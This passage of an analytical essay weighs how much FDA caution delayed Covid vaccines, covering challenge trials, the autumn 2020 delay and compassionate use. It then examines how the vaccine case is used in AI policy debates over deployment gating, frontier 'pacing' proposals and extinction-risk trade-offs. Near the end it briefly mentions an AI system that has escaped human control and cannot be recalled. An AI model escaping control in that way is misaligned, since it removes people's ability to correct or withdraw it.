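Cochrane answers that buyers would have supplied the information. But people who choose to buy a vaccine differ from people who do not. If buyers are cautious and run half the usual risk of infection, a vaccine that does nothing will appear 50% effective. If nurses and bus drivers buy first, and run twice the usual risk, a vaccine as good as CureVac's will appear slightly worse than useless, because the buyers' case rate will be 2 × 0.52 = 1.04 times everyone else's. A 95% effective vaccine would still look good in either group, so Cochrane's database would probably have shown in time that mRNA-1273 worked. It would have been far worse at distinguishing moderately effective vaccines from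 useless ones. Randomized trials would have solved that problem, but fewer people would have accepted a 50% chance of receiving a saline placebo when they could buy the vaccine.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

The critics' best answer to this problem was a human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. Researchers still assign volunteers to groups at random but don't have to wait for natural infections. If 100 people took part, half of them vaccinated, and the chosen dose of virus infected seven in ten unvaccinated people, the placebo group would produce 35 infections within about two weeks. Moderna's phase 3 trial needed 30,000 people and 112 days to report 90 placebo cases.

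Tens of thousands of people volunteered for human challenge trials. Advocates hoped to have a result in two to two and a half months, including the time to recruit people and give two injections, and Maxwell Tabarrok's August date rests on that hope. But a person who had studied the question for 1Day Sooner, which campaigned for the trials, recalled that in March 2020 the group's researchers expected preparation alone to take eight months if things went well. Preparation meant manufacturing a pure, well-characterized stock of the virus, getting regulators to accept it, and then giving small groups of people increasing amounts until researchers found a dose that reliably caused infection.

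Eight months from mid-March is mid-November, when Moderna announced its phase 3 result. Starting work in January or running dose-finding studies side by side could have brought the date forward. The former 1Day Sooner researcher thought some speeding up was possible and still believed that governments should have prepared the trials. Britain's challenge program, the first in the world, did not infect its first volunteer until March 2021, and its initial study was designed only to find the right dose of virus.

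Researchers would have enrolled only healthy young adults, who rarely die of Covid, so the trials would have provided little information about the old people who most needed protection. A few hundred volunteers would also have been too few to reveal an uncommon side effect. Alan Goldhammer made both objections in a comment on Henderson's Econlib post, and another commenter replied that a vaccine proven only in the young would still have been worth giving to nursing home staff.

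Many bioethicists had a different objection. Jeffrey Kahn, whom Tabarrok quotes, said that "we don't ask people to sacrifice themselves for the good of society". Tabarrok replies that society asks this of firefighters and miners all the time. He adds that people in the placebo groups of the ordinary trials caught Covid, and some died of it, without anyone calling those trials unethical. He thinks the difference lies in who would feel responsible. His argument is persuasive for informed adult volunteers, and the ban looks hard to defend on ethical grounds. The practical case for challenge trials is weaker than the moral one, because preparing them could have used up most of the time they were meant to save.

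### The last few weeks

In a smaller claim about the autumn, the economist Garett Jones estimated that releasing the vaccine only weeks sooner would probably have saved 100,000 Americans or more. Borrell wrote his Atlantic article in reply. Marginal Revolution's *How many lives were lost because of the vaccines holdup?* (2022) recommended the article as "excellent throughout", although the article's conclusions are much gentler on the FDA than Tabarrok's usual ones.

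Borrell argues that Jones's figure depends on a delay of six to eight weeks and a rollout by the end of October. Pfizer had considered applying after 32 cases, but waited for 94 and for the two-month safety data. Borrell thinks that without the safety rule, Pfizer could have applied before the November election and vaccinations could have started in the third week of November. He estimates that the delay was two to three weeks at most.

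He doubts that the FDA could have cut more than about a week from its review. British regulators authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA did. Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease scientist, told CBS that the British regulators had "really rushed through that approval", a remark he later tried to clarify, according to Fortune (2020). The FDA's commissioner, Stephen Hahn, denied that his agency could have been even a week faster, according to KFF Health News' *‘Useless And Unfortunate’*. But *Did the FDA Understaff Its Review of the Pfizer/BioNTech Vaccine?* (2020), an editorial, reported that the agency had apparently assigned one clinical reviewer and one statistician to work that normally takes months. That is a little hard to reconcile with Hahn's denial, since more staff might have saved some days.

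So few doses were available in November that the first ones would have had to go to the 1.4 million elderly people in nursing homes. By early December, about 5,000 of them were dying of Covid each week, which comes to 15,000 deaths over three weeks. Even a perfect vaccine could not have prevented all of these deaths, because protection takes time to build. The 15,000 figure is far below Jones's 100,000 and close to the 17,000 in Maxwell Tabarrok's first model. His second model gives a much higher figure because it counts the infections that each vaccination prevents in other people, but vaccinating nursing home residents does little to slow the spread outside the homes.

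The government could also have protected these residents without authorizing the vaccine for everyone. Borrell describes a proposal for compassionate use, which lets doctors prescribe an unapproved product to patients in particular need while trials continue. Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus coordinator, asked Fauci and Hahn to encourage Pfizer and Moderna to apply for it, according to Peter Marks, the FDA's head of vaccines. The program never went ahead. Giving every resident two doses would have taken 2.8 million doses, roughly what Pfizer hoped to have by the end of November. At the December death rate, Covid was killing one nursing home resident in 280 every week, so even a vaccine no better than CureVac's would have been worth having. But the companies had a reason to hesitate, because some residents would have died of other causes within hours of receiving a vaccine that had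 not yet been proved to work.

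## How the case is used in arguments about AI

Writers who cite the vaccine in arguments about AI tend to be asking how much sooner a very capable AI could change the world if trials, factories and governments kept to their usual pace.

### The factories of early 2020

In a 2021 online chat, published as *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagreed about whether it would make the economy boom before it became dangerous. Carl Shulman thought it would. He went through the American economy by sector and found plenty that could be automated without heavy regulatory barriers. The law already allowed robot factories, warehouses had few rules, and software companies could write code however they liked. Even in medicine and law, a licensed professional could pass on a machine's advice. He thought very capable chatbots would be enough to more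 than double GDP.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied by applying the same reasoning to early 2020, with the vaccine as his example. A forecaster who listed opportunities as Shulman did would have predicted that some country would let companies build mRNA vaccine factories well before FDA approval. The companies would sell early doses to individuals, or to countries such as Israel that would pay high prices, and the results would push other regulators to follow. Yudkowsky pointed out that this had not happened, and compared Shulman's forecast to a recipe that leaves out "how many teaspoons of disaster to add". He argued that people leave many obvious improvements undone, so he expected GDP to carry on much as usual until shortly before AI ended the world.

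Shulman answered that pharmaceuticals are among the most regulated tenth of the economy, so they are a poor guide to the rest. Regulators also moved far faster than normal in 2020, though he called the result "abysmal relative to what would be reasonable". He had correctly bet that vaccine approval and deployment would be faster than ever before. He added that past growth figures already include the effects of the usual blunders.

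Shulman has the better argument about this example. Manufacturers prepared factories and made doses before approval, several of them with funding from Operation Warp Speed. Russia approved a vaccine early, then had trouble making enough of it. Yudkowsky was right that nobody sold early mRNA doses abroad and learned from the results, but one missed opportunity in a heavily regulated industry is weak evidence about warehouses and software.

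### Working around the delays

The same disagreement came up in an online discussion about whether to slow AI down. One commenter argued that hundreds of millions of artificial researchers would speed up medicine less than people hoped, because designing the Covid vaccine had taken almost no time, while testing, making and distributing it had taken years.

One writer who expected more from AI gave two answers. The first was that the delays are short compared with the time AI could save. If a cure for cancer would otherwise arrive in 2200, and AI that can do the research arrives in 2035, then five years of trials and factory-building still bring the cure forward by 160 years. The second was that AI might find ways around the delays. It might verify drugs so reliably that regulators stopped requiring human trials, or that patients bought the drugs in countries where they were legal. To speed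 up manufacturing, the writer imagined 100 million of the most competent people alive working remotely on every step, planning how to use American factories and transport and guiding workers in real time.

The answer about proportion is persuasive, and the vaccine's history supports it. If the design had taken no time, authorization would have come after 340 days instead of 342. But stabilizing the spike protein had taken twelve years, and better researchers might have shortened that considerably, although some of the work was laboratory experiments that can't be rushed.

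The idea of working around the delays is more speculative. Better planning might have saved weeks in 2020, for example by predicting more accurately where the virus would spread and putting trial sites there. But planners could not have worked out what level of antibodies protects a person, because nobody had the data.

### Amodei's two uses of the vaccine

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, mentioned the vaccine in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay about what AI could do for the world. He rejected both the idea that superhuman AI would transform everything within days and the idea that it would add very little. He used the economic concept of marginal returns, which measure how much one more unit of something helps when other things are scarce. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, extra intelligence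 helps less when cells grow at a fixed speed, data are missing or the law requires a trial. Amodei expected these limits to constrain AI heavily at first and less as it found ways around them.

He blamed much of the slowness of clinical trials on drugs that barely work, since researchers need huge studies to detect a small benefit. The mRNA vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months, though he thought they "arguably should have been approved in ~2 months". Even if each drug took about a year, he argued, AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five or ten, because many projects could run at once.

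He is right that strong effects shorten trials. A trial of a 60% effective vaccine needs about 150 cases, and a trial of a 95% effective vaccine about a dozen, to have a 90% chance of meeting the FDA's requirement that the lower end of the efficacy interval exceed 30%. With 30,000 volunteers, and one in 1,000 unvaccinated people falling ill each week, the wait for cases drops from seven weeks to less than one.

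But a better vaccine would not shorten other parts of the schedule. Moderna's trial counted cases of Covid-19 only from 42 days after a volunteer joined, and side effects take just as long to appear however good the vaccine is. Amodei's figure of nine months is correct if he counted from the first injection. Two months after that injection was mid-May, when the only human results were from phase 1. Regulators would have had to judge the vaccine by antibody levels, and by that standard they would probably have approved CureVac's vaccine too.

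By 2026 Amodei was using the vaccine to emphasise how long a new treatment takes to reach people. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that getting the vaccine to everyone had taken eighteen months, and asked how long it would take to deliver cures that an AI had invented. He had a business reason to ask, because Anthropic has to order data centres a year or two ahead, and a company that orders too many goes bankrupt if the income from AI arrives even a year later than planned. He thought large revenues might come a year or two after the technology, and possibly as many as five years after it.

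### Why better drugs still need trials

Amodei also predicted in that interview that trials would take about a year once AI designed better drugs. Ruxandra Teslo, a genomics researcher, replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (Asimov Press, 2026) that he had confused a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 10% of drugs that enter human trials succeed. AI may raise that figure, but researchers must still recruit patients, ship vials and wait for patients' bodies to respond. Teslo does not mention the Covid vaccine, but others use it to make the same argument.

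She considers the objection that trials would become a formality if everyone already knew a drug would work. She answers that trials also teach researchers things they use to design the next drug. Large late trials mostly check whether a treatment works, but small early ones show how a drug behaves in the human body and how the disease reacts. Today's AI systems for drug design learn mainly from data on animals and on cells in dishes, which are imperfect guides to people. To predict with near certainty whether a new drug will work, they would need far more human data, which comes from trials, so faster design still depends on the pace of testing.

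Only a phase 3 trial revealed that CureVac's mRNA vaccine had failed. An AI trained on everything known in November 2020 would have had no example of an mRNA vaccine that produced antibodies but then performed poorly.

Teslo's own example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Researchers can test drugs for it on rats with their ovaries removed, and the results predict human responses unusually well. Phase 3 trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed 83.7% of the time, compared with an average of 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Researchers have to show that a drug prevents fractures, which are infrequent, so they typically follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. The Covid vaccine was easier to test because an epidemic produces thousands of illnesses within weeks. People who use the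 vaccine to estimate how long trials will delay AI's medical advances probably underestimate the delay for slow diseases.

She thinks some of this time could be avoided. Regulators could accept more surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that reliably predict the outcome patients care about. Bone density is one, but qualifying it for osteoporosis trials took twelve years, which she blames on scattered data, weak funding and a slow regulatory process rather than a lack of scientific ability. She also recommends Australia's system, in which most early trials can begin once an ethics committee approves them and the sponsor notifies the regulator. In February 2026 Marginal Revolution's *AI Won’t Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reprinted parts of her article without comment, and the excerpts do not mention the vaccine either.

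The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work* (August 2026), by the law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and the pharmaceutical scientist Sarfaraz Niazi, suggests a way to decide which trials are worth their time. The FDA would state, for every major piece of evidence it requires, which uncertainty that evidence is meant to resolve. It would accept laboratory analysis when that can settle the matter, as it often can for a near copy of an existing biological drug, but would insist on a real trial for an Alzheimer's drug aimed at a target never tested in people. The paper does not discuss the Covid vaccine, but its rule fits that case well. By January 2020 researchers had good reason to believe that two prolines would hold the spike shut, but only a trial in people could show whether the resulting antibodies would prevent illness.

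### An FDA for AI

The FDA's critics in 2020 held it responsible for deaths during the wait. The same complaint could easily be made against deployment gating, which means requiring an AI system to pass tests or obtain permission before release. The argument would be that officials get more blame for a bad approval than for a slow one, so they will wait too long, and people will die whom the AI would have saved.

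Neither Max Tegmark nor Dean Ball made that argument when they debated an "FDA for AI" in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a 2025 podcast hosted by Liron Shapira, so the version above has no named author. Tegmark is an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology. Ball helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Tegmark did mention Moderna, but as one of the drug companies that spend far more on safety than AI companies do because they cannot sell anything without approval.

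Tegmark wants AI companies to persuade independent experts, with numbers, that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. His main example is thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. He says it harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but that figure is far too high. The FDA never approved the drug for sale, and most of its roughly 10,000 victims were born in other countries. The true history supports his argument better, because regulators prevented most of the harm in the United States by making the manufacturer wait.

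Ball thinks the analogy with the FDA is poor. Regulators usually ask for positive statements about parts, such as the metal in a turbine blade, and he does not see what the equivalent would be for a system that can do almost anything. He expects established interests to press any regulator with broad enough powers to block useful systems because they threaten jobs. He also argues that an approval system freezes the assumptions of its time. The FDA judges drugs by average results in large populations, while scientists now know that one patient's cancer can differ greatly from another's. Ball would rely first on lawsuits against companies that cause harm and write standards later, from experience. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?", and Ball agreed that lawsuits do not work for disasters of that size.

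Ball could have cited the FDA's two-month safety rule as some support, since it penalized large trials for no good reason. But that flaw added a few weeks of delay at most, and the evidence the FDA required from the same trial showed clearly whether the vaccine worked.

People who wanted vaccines sooner can still support a slowdown in AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, who was furious with the FDA in 2020, has since mocked the opponents of an open letter that asks for slower AI development. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he compares them to children demanding all their Christmas presents on time, and says the signatories would like to wait a little "before we order even more presents". These positions are consistent if he thinks that a vaccine released too early might fail, whereas an AI might kill everyone.

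### A wait of 60 to 90 days

In November 2026 Amodei proposed a more specific gate, under which a company that trains a frontier model, one at the leading edge of ability, would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Amodei says models cannot yet do this without human help but could soon. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version and has separately delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on safeguards.

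In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Critics say his plan is too weak, the opposite of the usual complaint about the FDA. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls it a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and probably an international agreement.

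*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses a mathematical model of AI progress to estimate how much a waiting period would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human. It estimates a delay of about four months for a 60-day wait and 37 days for a 14-day wait. The delay is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly less capable than the new one.

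### Comparing the two kinds of waiting

The early mRNA-1273 volunteers had agreed to the risk, and any harm from the vaccine would mostly have been limited to them. The danger that worries Tegmark would affect everybody, including people who had never used AI. Delay harms people in both cases. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still calls for slower progress.

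A rough calculation shows how the case for delay depends on the estimated risk. About 150,000 people die worldwide every day. If superintelligent AI prevented one in ten of those deaths from the day it arrived, a 126-day delay would lead to 1.9 million deaths that it would have prevented. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save as many lives as it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one in 4,200. Ball puts the entire risk of an AI takeover that kills huge numbers of people at around one in 10,000. On his figures, a 126-day delay would lose more lives than it saved even if it removed that risk completely, and only a delay of less than about 53 days could be worth it. Tegmark thinks humanity has a more than 90% chance of losing control of superintelligence if nobody regulates it, and on his figures a 126-day delay would be well worth it. Like Henderson and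 Hooper's estimate, this calculation exaggerates the harm of waiting because it assumes that the benefits reach everyone at once.

Mistakes are also harder to reverse in some AI cases than in others. Nobody can undo an injection, but health officials can stop a vaccination campaign the same day, and the FDA withdrew its authorization of hydroxychloroquine after less than three months. An AI company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Epstein and Niazi mention Anthropic temporarily did in 2026 during a dispute with the government. But a company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded, nor could it recall a system that had escaped human control.

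Before anyone saw the vaccine trial's results, Moderna and the FDA had agreed on how many cases to count and how effective the vaccine had to be. The FDA also based its two months of follow-up on how soon harmful reactions usually appear. Amodei's 60 days is almost the same length, but nobody has shown that dangerous behaviour in an AI model usually appears within any particular period. Epstein and Niazi's rule would be useful here. A company that waits 60 days should be able to name what it expects to learn between day 14 and day 60.

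Moderna also had little use for its vaccine before authorization, apart from testing it. Stored doses earned no money and did not help anyone design the next vaccine. An AI company can use a new model in its own research as soon as training ends, so a rule that covered only public release would leave it free to build a more powerful successor in private. Amodei's wait covers that internal work but not release. Under Anthropic's 14-day version, customers could in principle use a new model before the company's own researchers are allowed to use it to improve the next one.
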